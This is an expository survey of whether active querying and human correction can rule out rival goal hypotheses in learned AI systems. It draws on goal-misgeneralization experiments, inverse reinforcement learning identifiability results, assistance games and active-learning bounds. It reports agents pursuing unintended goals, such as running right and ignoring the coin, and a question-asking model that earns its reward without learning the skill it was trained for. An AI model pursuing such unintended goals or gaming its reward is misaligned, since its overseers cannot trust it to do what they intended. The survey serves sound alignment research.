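# Whether active querying and human correction can eliminate rival goal hypotheses

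## What rival goals are, and what a learner can ask about them

People rarely write down in full what they want a machine-learning system to do. They show it examples, reward it for good results or tell it which of two attempts they prefer, and the system generalises from these. The intended goal is what the person wants the system to pursue in every situation it may face. But any finite record of examples and feedback also fits other goals, and some of these, called rival goal hypotheses, recommend different actions in situations the record does not cover. Researchers have two main remedies. In active querying, the system chooses questions to ask a person. In correction, a person responds to something the system did wrong by showing or saying what it should have done. Researchers disagree about how much these remedies can achieve.

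### Two examples

*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen et al., 2022) gives a simple example. Someone trains an image classifier on red squares and blue circles, with one label for the squares and another for the circles. A blue square belongs with the squares if the person meant to sort by shape, and with the circles if they meant to sort by colour. Both rules fit the training data equally well. One label for a blue square would show which rule the person meant, but more red squares and blue circles would not, however many were added.

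In the second example, the system acts instead of labelling. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to test how well agents perform on levels they were not trained on. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Obstacles lie between them, some moving, and touching one kills the character. Only the coin brings reward. The level ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

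In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" called for the same moves. When the coin was then placed elsewhere, the agents still cleared the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, where an agent in a new situation competently pursues an unintended goal that matched the intended one in training. "Go to the tall wall at the end" would also explain the agents' behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments before they could say that "go right" described the agents better.

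Those agents are no longer state of the art, but the fault still occurs. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) reproduced it with a standard training method in grid-world mazes, where a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in one corner. The mouse learns to head for the corner.

### The consistent set

One way to reason about such cases is to keep track of every candidate goal that the evidence so far has not ruled out. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) presents a learning method based on this idea. The method keeps the set of all rules that agree with the examples so far, and removes a rule when a new example contradicts it. Learning theory calls this set the version space, though "consistent set" is a plainer name.

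Take the coloured shapes again, and suppose that the red squares carried the label "yes" and the blue circles "no". Shape and colour are not the only candidates. At least four rules fit:

- yes to anything red
- yes to any square
- yes only to red squares
- yes to anything that is red or square

Another red square removes none of the four rules, since they all give "yes". A blue square removes two whatever the person answers, because the second and fourth rules give "yes" and the others give "no". A red circle then separates the remaining pair. One label was enough to decide between shape and colour, but choosing among four rules takes two. The number of questions a learner needs therefore depends on which rules it considers at the start.

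A yes-or-no question is most informative when it splits the candidates evenly. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) derives this by assuming that all the candidates are equally likely and that the person answers truthfully. It scores a question by its expected information gain, which is the drop in uncertainty averaged over the possible answers. With eight equally likely candidates, the uncertainty is three bits. A question that splits them four against four always leaves two bits. A question that sets one candidate against the other seven leaves about two and a half on average, because seven times out of eight the answer removes only that one candidate. Ten questions are enough for a thousand candidates and twenty for a million, but only if a halving question is available at every step.

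### Goals for systems that act

Labels are not enough to describe the task of an agent such as the CoinRun player, so researchers use a few more terms. A state is the situation at one moment, such as where the character and the coin are. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as jump. An environment consists of the states, the available actions and what each action leads to. The goal is specified separately by a reward function, which gives each state a number. The agent does better the more reward it collects over time. Each CoinRun level is an environment, and "get the coin" and "go right" are two reward functions that make the same moves best in every training level.

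Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this by calling a level non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the rival goal is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal. Such levels never produce a training signal against the rival, however many the agent plays. Only a distinguishing level, where some best way of pursuing the rival does poorly on the intended goal, can expose the rival.

A learner has identified a goal when all the reward functions left in the consistent set make the same actions optimal in every environment. The set doesn't have to shrink to a single reward function, because some differences between reward functions never affect which actions are best. For example, adding five to the reward of every state gives no plan an advantage over another. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person whose private reward function stays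 the same across many tasks, while each task adds a known reward of its own. It shows that, in this setting, two private reward functions make the same actions optimal in all tasks exactly when they differ by a constant, so a learner doesn't need to tell such a pair apart.

Watching a person in one task cannot eliminate every rival goal, since infinitely many reward functions fit what the person did. Richer feedback in one environment generally can't either. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that even unlimited, perfect feedback in one environment leaves ambiguity if the available paths do not vary everything the reward depends on. For example, a robot that works only in rooms without rugs cannot learn how its owner feels about rugs, however much feedback it collects there.

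### What each kind of answer rules out

A query is a question the learner chooses to ask a person, and it can request things other than a label. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats whatever the person does in response to any type of query as a choice from a set of options, made more or less in line with the intended reward. The learner then infers which reward functions would favour that choice. Sometimes the options are explicit, but often the learner has to guess what else the person could have done.

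In their example, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it. The owner might care about staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a target square. The owner compares a path around the rug with one across it and picks the first. That choice rules out half of the possible reward functions, the ones that favour walking on the rug. But both paths end at the target, so the choice doesn't show whether the target matters.

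A demonstration rules out more rival goals. By walking the robot along one path, the owner chooses it over every other path, including those that stop short of the target and those that graze the rug. A correction in mid-route, such as a push to one side, rules out nearly as many, but in this room it doesn't settle the value of the target, because every path the owner could have pushed the robot onto still ends there. Switching the robot off shows only that stopping at that point was better than carrying on.

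People can also give feedback in words. "Avoid the rug" allows every path that keeps off the rug. Reading instructions literally causes trouble, because a robot that never moves obeys "do not go into the water." The learner has to reason that someone who wanted a motionless robot would have asked for one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds ratings to the same scheme, along with descriptions in which a person assigns a value to a kind of state and action.

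Larian and colleagues compared how well four forms of feedback narrow the set of possible goals, using a simulated teacher who knows the true reward function and makes no mistakes. With a budget of five queries, demonstrations left the least ambiguity and emergency stops the most. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the least, because they can rank any two paths, while a demonstration only ranks one path above others from the same starting point. Jeon and colleagues had found much the same in their simulations, where demonstrations were best to request early on and comparisons were better for fine-tuning.

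The ranking does not always hold. When Larian and colleagues drew queries at random in a grid world with lava, emergency stops outperformed comparisons. The stops clustered just before the agent stepped into the lava, whereas two random paths seldom differed in whether they touched it. A learner gains nothing from even a usually better type of query if the remaining candidate goals all predict the same answer.

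Language models have made it much more practical to ask clarifying questions in words. Kobalczyk and colleagues have a model write a sample of solutions that fit the request, then pick the question that would split the sample most evenly. In a game of twenty questions and in code generation, this worked better than prompting the model directly for a good question. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to ask questions, rewarding each one by how much the answer raised the probability that the model assigned to the user's true goal. On simulated retail and airline tasks, this raised agents' success rate by 3.7% over agents without clarification and added 0.3 steps on average.

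That is a modest gain, and the training requires a record of the true goal. It also requires a simulated user who reveals nothing in response to a vague question. Deng and colleagues warn that with a more forthcoming user, the model tends to earn the reward without learning to ask useful questions.

### Who picks the situation

A learner that requests a label for a blue square picks the case itself, but it can also leave the search to the person. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) studies a query in which the learner names a group of candidates and asks for a case that they all get wrong. For some problems, this is exponentially more powerful than asking for labels. Suppose the unknown rule is "yes" inside a short interval on a line and "no" everywhere else. A learner that picks its own points may miss the interval many times, while a person who knows where it is can point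 to it at once.

Corrections usually arise in situations the learner did not choose. Amin and colleagues analyse both this arrangement and one in which the agent chooses the tasks and the person demonstrates the best behaviour in each. When the agent does not choose, the tasks come from the environment and may be as unhelpful as possible. The agent proposes what it would do, and the person gives a demonstration only if the proposal is seriously worse than the best available. In their example of a self-driving car, the task reward covers parallel parking, and the person's own reward function covers courtesy to other drivers, which is hard to spell out. The person would correct a car that parked neatly but boxed in its neighbours.

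When the environment chooses the tasks, the learner is not guaranteed to identify the person's goals. If the same task arrives every day, the learner may err once and then copy the demonstration, making no more mistakes but learning nothing more about those goals. So Amin and colleagues look for a mistake bound, a limit on how many serious errors the learner can make in total, whatever tasks it faces.

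Some arrangements are mixed. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents decide when to ask an expert for help, while the game still decided which levels they faced. In every arrangement, the query distribution is the range of situations about which the learner asks and people give corrections.

### Learners with a list and learners without one

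A learner can strike out candidate goals only if it keeps a set of them, and some learners do. Mitchell's method holds its rules explicitly, and the algorithm of Amin and colleagues maintains a region of possible reward functions and cuts away part of it after each mistake. When such a learner eliminates a hypothesis, the hypothesis leaves the set and no longer influences anything the learner does. But the intended goal must be in the set from the start, because elimination cannot add it.

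A neural network, by contrast, is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training nudges the weights until the outputs score well on the training data, without ever listing candidate goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how two settings of the weights can both do well in training but behave differently later, and how the network's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and chance, such as the random starting weights, determine which one training produces.

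An experiment by Langosco and colleagues is close to a game version of the red-square example. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The agent had learned to favour colour over shape, though nobody had decided that it should or raised the question during training.

Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with a network if the network's behaviour achieves that goal well, even if the network doesn't represent the goal internally. Eliminating "go right" from a CoinRun agent therefore means changing the weights until the agent's behaviour no longer fits "go right". A correction may change the behaviour only in the situation where it was given.

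A second difference is that a single contradiction eliminates a candidate from an explicit list, while training tolerates small shortfalls. Suppose scores range from zero to one and training stops within 0.01 of the best average score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if distinguishing levels make up no more than one in a hundred training levels, some policy passes training and still pursues the rival goal everywhere in deployment. The theorem leaves open whether training would find such a policy. Even so, the rival goal "go right" could survive when the training data contains evidence against it.

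A network can be given something like a list of hypotheses. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained networks with several output heads that all fit the labelled data, but whose predictions on unlabelled data from the new setting are as close as possible to statistically independent. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head that always gave the opposite of another head's answer would still rely on the same features. If the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, one head may sort by animal and another by background, and a label for one cow in the desert is then enough to identify the right head. In tests where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, this method did better with four labels from the new setting than two ordinary retraining methods did with 128. However, it needs pictures from the new setting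 on which the heads can disagree, and the list is short, usually only two heads. The samples that Kobalczyk and colleagues draw from a language model have a similar limit, because a solution missing from the sample cannot affect the choice of question.

A network learns to ask questions from examples, and those examples can also be interpreted in more than one way. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a now very old language model, ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknown values, in which it had to ask for each value before answering. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. The examples fitted "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first" equally well.

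### The question and four views of it

After a finite number of queries and corrections, a set of goal hypotheses remains that fits all the feedback so far. Either all of these goals imply the same actions as the intended goal in every environment, or they agree in the queried cases and differ elsewhere. For a trained network, we need to ask whether some setting of the weights would fit every answer and correction so far but still lead to misbehavior outside the query distribution, and whether training would produce that setting.

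Researchers have taken four views on whether querying and correction can eliminate rival goals. The first is that a learner can identify the goal with few questions if it is free to choose its situations and chooses them well. The second is that querying only moves the ambiguity to situations nobody asks about. The third is that the answers are themselves ambiguous, because what a person says or does can fit more than one goal. The fourth is that the learner doesn't need to identify the goal, because it can act safely while several rivals remain possible.

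## The case that well-chosen situations identify the goal

The optimistic view is that rival goals survive because the learner has watched the person in too few situations, so a learner that could set up the right situations would soon eliminate them. The main support for this view comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of someone pursuing it.

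### Why one environment is not enough

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. In every state, the person's action must lead to at least as much expected future reward as any other action. Each comparison gives a linear inequality, and a reward function is consistent with the behaviour if it satisfies them all. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because every action is then equally good.

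Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the current statement of the problem. It covers rewards that depend on the action as well as the state, and a person who usually but not always picks the better action. Two reward functions, r and r̃, then produce the same behaviour in an environment exactly when

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

Here, s is a state, a is an action, and β is the weight the person puts on reward one step later. Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, and E[Φ(s′)] is its average over the states the action may lead to. Every choice of Φ therefore gives another reward function that fits the behaviour equally well.

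For example, let β be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in the kitchen of a house and 0 in every other room. Compared with the true reward function, the rival gives ten points more for being in the kitchen and nine points less for any action that leads there. Ten points one step later are worth nine now, so the two changes cancel and both reward functions lead to the same behaviour in this house. Now suppose that turning left in the hallway leads to the kitchen in this house but to the garden in another. In the second house, the rival still deducts nine points for turning left, but the garden doesn't provide the extra ten points that would offset the deduction. A robot that had learned the rival would avoid the garden for no reason its owner would recognise.

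If the reward depends on the state alone, however, Kang notes that one environment can be enough to recover it up to a constant, provided that the actions move the person between states in varied enough ways. This works because the person in the model is slightly random, so how often they take the second-best action shows how close it is to the best. A person who always took the best action would not reveal this.

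### Differences of unit and differences of goal

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this ambiguity contains two problems, only one of which matters. The one that doesn't matter is that some reward functions represent the same goal in different ways. Suppose four states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each removes an amount the person would receive in any state. Dividing by 3 then changes the unit, like switching from cents to dollars. The resulting rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 make the same actions optimal as the original rewards in every environment. Amin and Singh prove that two reward functions have the same optimal actions in every environment exactly when they become identical after being rescaled so that the worst state is 0 and the best is 1.

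In their later work with Jiang, the task reward is known, which fixes the unit for measuring a person's private concerns. Someone whose private concerns counted double would trade them off differently against the task, so the only harmless ambiguity is the added constant.

No experiment can rule out that the person cares about nothing, since an indifferent person might do anything. Amin and Singh exclude this case by definition, requiring a learner to find the right answer only when the person prefers some states to others.

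The differences between possible goals that matter are the ones a further experiment could expose. In one of their mazes, the person always takes the shortest path to a square x. This could be because only x is valuable, or because another square, y, is also worth a little and the person goes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Moving the walls and observing the person's route again shows that y is worth something. A third arrangement of the walls shows how much, because the person prefers y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four.

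### Finding the goal by halving

Amin and Singh give an algorithm that finds the rescaled reward of every state to within any chosen error, provided the learner can build any environment from a known list of states and decide where each action leads.

The procedure first looks for the best and worst states. Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first environment pairs A with B and C with D. In each state, one action stays put and the other moves to the partner. The person moves from A to B but stays in B, which shows that B is worth at least as much as A. In the same way, D beats C. A second environment pairs the winners, B and D, which shows that D is best. It can also pair the losers, A and C, which shows that A is worst. Each round halves the number of candidates, so finding the best of a hundred states takes seven rounds.

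The next stage places every other state on the scale between A and D. The learner makes A and D inescapable. In each remaining state, the person can either stay for good or take a gamble that leads to A with probability α and otherwise to D. On the rescaled rewards, the gamble is worth 1 − α. The state is worth at least that much if the person stays, and at most that much if they gamble. The learner searches for the α at which the two options are equal in value.

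State C is worth 2/3, so its balance point is a probability of 1/3. The learner doesn't know this and starts in the middle:

| Probability of ending in A | Worth of the gamble | What the person does in C | Balance point lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | stays | 0 and 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | gambles | 1/4 and 1/2 |
| 3/8 | 5/8 | stays | 1/4 and 3/8 |

The first three tests show that C is worth between 5/8 and 3/4. Each test halves the interval, so after seven its width is 1/128, which is below 0.01.

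The same seven environments also locate B's value. The first gamble in B also has even odds, but B is worth only 1/3, so the person takes it. The next environment therefore offers a probability of 3/4 in B and 1/4 in C. The two tests can't interfere with each other, because a gamble in B leads only to A or D. The learner also sees what the person would do from every state, not just along one path, so testing ten thousand states would take no more gambling environments than testing two.

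The total number of environments grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For a hundred states and an error of 0.01, the total is at most 21: seven rounds to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven of gambles. For a million states and the same error, it is at most 47. These totals understate the human effort, because the person has to show a choice in every state of each environment. With a million states, the gambling stage alone would require about seven million choices.

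Amin and colleagues reached a simpler result in 2017 by measuring the person's private reward against the known task reward. They assume that the private reward for each state lies between −1 and 1, and that it is 0 for one reference state. Their first theorem shows that a learner free to choose the tasks can find every state's private reward to within ε after a number of demonstrations that is proportional to log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on the number of states.

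The proof uses the same layout for every task. From any state, the person can stay or move to the reference state, which has no exit. Each task starts in a randomly chosen state, so the demonstrated policy must cover every state. The learner varies only the task reward, adding a known bonus or penalty to each state, and the person stays whenever the private reward plus this addition is more than zero. Suppose a state's private reward is 0.3. The person stays when nothing is added, so the reward is at least 0. They leave when the penalty is 0.5, so the reward is at most 0.5. They stay when the penalty is 0.25, so the reward is at least 0.25. Seven tasks shrink the width of the possible range from 2 to 1/64, so its midpoint is within 0.01 of the true reward.

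This learner first picks a layout that offers a real choice everywhere, then changes only the task rewards. Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that can set the task rewards but not the layout. If every action leads to the same place, changing the rewards reveals nothing. Otherwise, the guaranteed accuracy depends on how much the available courses of action differ in the states they visit.

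### Choosing among the environments available

Amin and Singh call the learner that can build any environment "omnipotent", and they consider it unrealistic. They propose a greedy rule for the more ordinary case, where the experimenter has a limited number of environments and wants to use as few as possible. For each environment, the learner considers every behaviour the person might still show there and finds the one that would eliminate the least of the consistent set, measured by volume. It then picks the environment where this minimum is largest.

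The greedy rule works well here because observations have diminishing returns. An observation never removes more from a set than it would from a larger set that contains it. Amin and Singh prove that if the best possible strategy can guarantee some reduction in volume with n environments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that reduction using at most n ln(V/ε) environments, where V is an upper bound on the starting volume.

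Simulated tests of the rule used mazes of ten squares by ten. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The learner could put up walls but could not make other changes, such as having an action carry the agent from one corner to another. After each maze it saw the agent's best move from every square. Computing the greedy choice exactly was infeasible, so the learner sampled ten candidate mazes each time and approximated the consistent set with a thousand sampled reward functions.

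Error was measured as the largest mistake about the reward of any single square. With one maze, the error stayed above 5, even for the best of 100 random mazes and the best setting of a standard method for picking one reward function from the set. After 25 mazes, the greedy learner's error was 0.27, while the better of two learners that drew their mazes at random had an error of 0.97. The greedy learner had reached that level after 16 mazes. An error of 0.97 is almost the difference between a square worth 1 and an empty one, so the random learner could still miss a lesser goal entirely. It had also nearly stopped improving, perhaps because it could learn nothing more from typical random mazes.

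These results prompted the question of how many environments a learner needs. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that two can be enough if they are sufficiently different, again for a person who is slightly random in a known way. One environment can also be enough if the learner sees the same goal pursued with two different degrees of patience. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into a test that a learner can run before it collects any behaviour. Each environment leaves one unknown number per state, the Φ of Kang's formula. Because both environments must share one reward function, linear equations link the two sets of unknowns. If S is the number of states, the reward is recoverable up to a constant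 exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2S − 1, which means the equations determine everything except the constant.

In practice the learner sees sample demonstrations rather than exact choice probabilities, and each demonstration takes human time. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the first guarantees for a learner that picks its environments under these conditions. Their learner first goes through the available environments in turn, until its estimate of the reward is good enough to guide its choices. It then requests each demonstration where it expects to gain the most information about parts of the reward it still knows poorly. The guaranteed limit on its shortfall in any available environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. After the warm-up, that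 rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are.

Villin and colleagues tried this on sets of 100 random mazes with three goal squares each. With 20 demonstrations, a version without the warm-up did as well as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The version without the warm-up often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls block all three goals but leave the rest open, the simulated demonstrator wanders evenly, which shows that it values all the ordinary squares alike.

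Another of their experiments separates the benefit of variety from the benefit of choice. The learners trained on ten environments and were tested on 1,000 new ones. When the ten all differed from one another to a similar degree, the worst shortfall in reward was 0.18 for a learner confined to one environment, 0.032 for one that took them in turn and 0.029 for one that chose, so nearly all the improvement came from variety. When the ten were a mixture of similar and very different environments, the figures were 0.24, 0.20 and 0.13. Choosing made a large difference in this case, and it helps most when informative situations are rare.

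Choosing environments well cannot reveal aspects of the reward that none of the environments test. Villin and colleagues split a learner's possible shortfall in a new environment into a part that shrinks with more demonstrations and a part that remains however many are given. The second part comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but did not affect anyone's behaviour in the old ones. Larian and colleagues illustrate this with two small grid worlds. A reward learned in the first carries over to the second, but teaching in the second leaves ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

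Rolland and colleagues identify a case where even demonstrations in an unlimited supply of environments don't reveal the full reward function. This happens when some feature of the world changes regardless of what the person does, as the weather does, or share prices for a small investor. A person may care a great deal about such a feature, but they can't influence it, so their behavior doesn't show how much they care. This gap does no harm while the system can't influence the feature either, but it would matter for a system that could move the market.

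### A person with a reason to teach

So far the person has acted as if nobody were learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. Someone who makes a cup of coffee as quickly as possible doesn't show a robot where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left on the heat.

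An assistance game is a two-player game in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward function. Because the person shares the reward from the robot's later successes, the person has a reason to give up a little reward now to make the goal clearer, and the robot has a reason to learn it.

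In one example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and a robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The robot watches the person make two items, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the person very slightly prefers staples, and someone who ignored the robot would make two of them, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that the person prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains about four on the robot's.

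The same calculation shows when teaching is worthwhile. Making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. One of each is therefore better than two of either when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A demonstrator who ignored the robot would make one of each only at θ = 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this case to prove that expert demonstrations are not always the best ones, even for a robot that expects them.

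They also ran a simulation in which a robot learned about a grid from one demonstrated path. The expert path went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teaching path visited both valuable areas. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot estimated the reward more accurately and performed better after seeing teaching paths than after seeing expert paths. It learned most when it expected the person to be good but not perfect. If it expected perfection, many reward functions led to the same path, and the person had no way to signal which one was right.

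Solving such games is hard because the robot has to plan over everything it might learn. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the computation exponentially. In the larger games they could then solve, the simulated person again chose actions to teach the robot, and the robot interpreted them as teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which this mutual understanding lets the robot identify the goal in one step. The person signals the goal by choosing between actions that serve the task equally well. Standard inference considers only how well an action serves each goal, so it can't tell these actions apart, which limits how well it can identify the goal.

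*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test so far, in which an assistant was trained to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. If all were equally likely, finding the right one would take about 1,330 yes-or-no answers, even if each answer ruled out half of the remaining plans. But houses follow regular patterns, and the assistant uses these patterns. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the person broke a single block, it removed the rest of the excess. With a simulated partner, it cut the partner's building actions from 200 to 158 and built 27% of the house itself. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions, and they rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human.

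This help is useful, but it falls well short of identifying the goal. On average, a fifth of the house was still missing or wrong when the simulated games ended. The assistant also depends on a model of how people build, and Laidlaw and colleagues had to develop one that predicted real players well. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same framework to conversational assistants that decide when to ask a clarifying question. In that paper, the assistant's user model differs from the simulated user, which is closer to real conditions.

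Research has also begun on how a person and an assistant could learn to cooperate. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods by which the two, learning separately over many rounds, approach at least 63% of the best value they could achieve together. They do so faster if they agree beforehand on a code that links the person's actions to what the assistant should do.

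Amin and colleagues object that assistance games, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set them up, take place in a single environment, so the goal remains ambiguous. They suggest combining assistance games with teaching across many tasks. Their objection holds for a robot that interprets each action by the reward it brings. Even an owner who is keen to teach can't show such a robot whether rugs matter in a room without rugs, because no path there is better or worse for rugs.

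The objection that the room limits what a robot can learn has less force if the robot and its owner share a code. The owner could then tap the wall twice to mean "keep off rugs", even in a room without rugs. The robot would no longer need to see the right situations, but somebody would have to establish the code first, and the robot would have to interpret the owner's signals correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal solution assumes someone can program both players with a joint plan, which is impossible when one of them is human.

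### What the theorems assume

The identification theorems are mathematically sound, so the dispute is about whether their assumptions hold outside the model. The binary search requires a complete list of states and knowledge of which state the person is in. A maze's hundred squares provide that list, but in a home or an office someone has to decide what counts as a difference between two situations. If the list doesn't record whether a guest is asleep, the learner can't discover that the owner wants quiet while guests sleep, however many environments it builds. Villin and colleagues similarly assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows. Their guarantees cover only small, finite environments of this kind, and they leave neural networks to future work.

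Free choice of environments is the most demanding requirement. The gambles in Amin and Singh's algorithm would confront a person with a real chance of spending the rest of their life in the worst state on the list. Nobody could run that experiment, and describing it to the person would replace observed behaviour with an answer to a hypothetical question. Staging situations is easy in some settings. Villin and colleagues mention robotics laboratories, where researchers can change the weight or friction of an object, and driving simulators, where they can change the road conditions. In both, human demonstrations are harder to obtain than new situations, so it makes sense to choose the situations carefully. A learner that cannot choose its tasks has to settle for a bound on the number of mistakes it makes.

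The person must also behave optimally, or at least err in a way the learner knows. One wrong choice sends a binary search into the wrong half of the interval, and every later test stays there. Villin and colleagues show that their method degrades more gently, adding error in proportion to how far the person falls short of the assumed behaviour, although people's actual errors are less regular than either model allows.

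Finally, a learner that works by elimination can identify the intended goal only if that goal is among the candidates from the start. A search over all possible rewards on a list of states includes every assignment of numbers to those states within the limits, but some goals can't be expressed that way. For example, someone who wants a robot to return whatever it borrows cares about what happened earlier, and two identical rooms can have different histories. Unless the description of a state includes that history, no reward function in the set expresses this goal, and halving the set will only lead the learner to a wrong one.

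## The case that some rivals cost one question each

Binary search is fast because the learner can always find a question that splits the remaining candidates roughly in half. Some sets of candidates offer no such question, and a learner facing one may do no better by choosing questions carefully than by asking about every situation in order.

### A million rivals with one exception each

Suppose a household robot has to learn when its owner wants the floor vacuumed. It describes each situation by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone is asleep, whether a guest is in the house and whether a window is open. This gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible situations. One candidate, the base goal, is "vacuum unless someone is asleep". For every situation, there is also a rival that gives the opposite answer there and agrees with the base goal everywhere else. For example, one rival differs from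 the base goal only when nobody is asleep, a guest is in the house, a window is open and the other 17 features take one particular set of values.

That makes 1,048,577 candidates. If the base goal is right, each question eliminates only the rival whose exception lies in the situation the robot asks about, because all the other candidates predict the owner's answer. Confirming the base goal therefore takes 1,048,576 questions, in whatever order the robot asks them. An owner who answered one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need a year. If each question could halve the candidates, about 20 would be enough.

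If all candidates are equally likely, the first question yields an expected information gain of about 0.00002 bits, while a question that split the candidates in half would yield one bit. The gap widens with more features. With 30 features, the robot would need over a billion questions to confirm the base goal, while halving would take only ten more questions than before.

The theorems on choosing environments don't contradict this, because they count environments, and in each environment the person shows a choice in every state.

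### The star number

Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, define the star number, which measures the extent to which a set of candidates has this problem. It is the largest number of situations for which one can choose a base rule, and one rival per situation, so that each rival disagrees with the base rule in its own situation and in none of the others. For the vacuuming candidates, the star number is 1,048,576.

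Many sets of candidates have a much smaller star number. If the owner wants a window open whenever the temperature is above some cutoff, the star number is 2. Lowering the cutoff slightly changes the answer for a temperature just below it, and raising it slightly changes the answer for one just above. With three temperatures, at least two are on the same side of the cutoff, and moving the cutoff far enough to change the answer for the farther one also changes it for the nearer one.

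Suppose the owner wants quiet during at most one unbroken period of the day, which could be of any length. The star number is then infinite. If the base rule is "no quiet period", then however many moments in the day we pick, a short enough quiet period around each one gives a rival that differs from the base rule at that moment and at none of the others. If the robot knows that any quiet period lasts at least an hour, the star number falls to between 48 and 50. Moments slightly more than half an hour apart can each be the middle of a one-hour quiet period that misses their neighbours, and about 48 such moments fit into a day.

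Hanneke and Yang also prove how the star number affects the number of questions a learner needs. Their result assumes that the answers are correct, that the intended rule is among the candidates and that the learner picks its questions from a large pool of cases. Let ε be the tolerated error rate, meaning the share of situations, weighted by how often they arise, that the learner may get wrong. In the worst case, the number of questions needed is at least proportional to the star number or to 1/ε, whichever is smaller. As ε shrinks, that number grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε if the star number is finite, but at least as fast as 1/ε if it is infinite. A learner given answers about randomly drawn cases needs a number of answers that also grows at about the rate of 1/ε, provided the candidates can be learned from random cases at all. Choosing the questions therefore saves almost nothing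 when the star number is infinite.

This is because the guarantee has to hold however often each situation arises. Suppose the robot meets only 1,000 moments, all equally often, and any of them could be the one moment of quiet. If its error rate must stay below one in a thousand, it can't miss an exception at even one moment, so it has to ask about nearly all of them. For an error rate of one in a million, learning a temperature cutoff takes about 20 questions, while learning a quiet period of unknown length can take on the order of a million.

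This is a worst case, and an owner's actual goal may be much easier to learn. If the quiet period lasts eight hours, a few questions spread over the day will find it, and two binary searches will then find its ends. But a robot that has heard only "no" so far can't tell whether there is no quiet period or just a short one.

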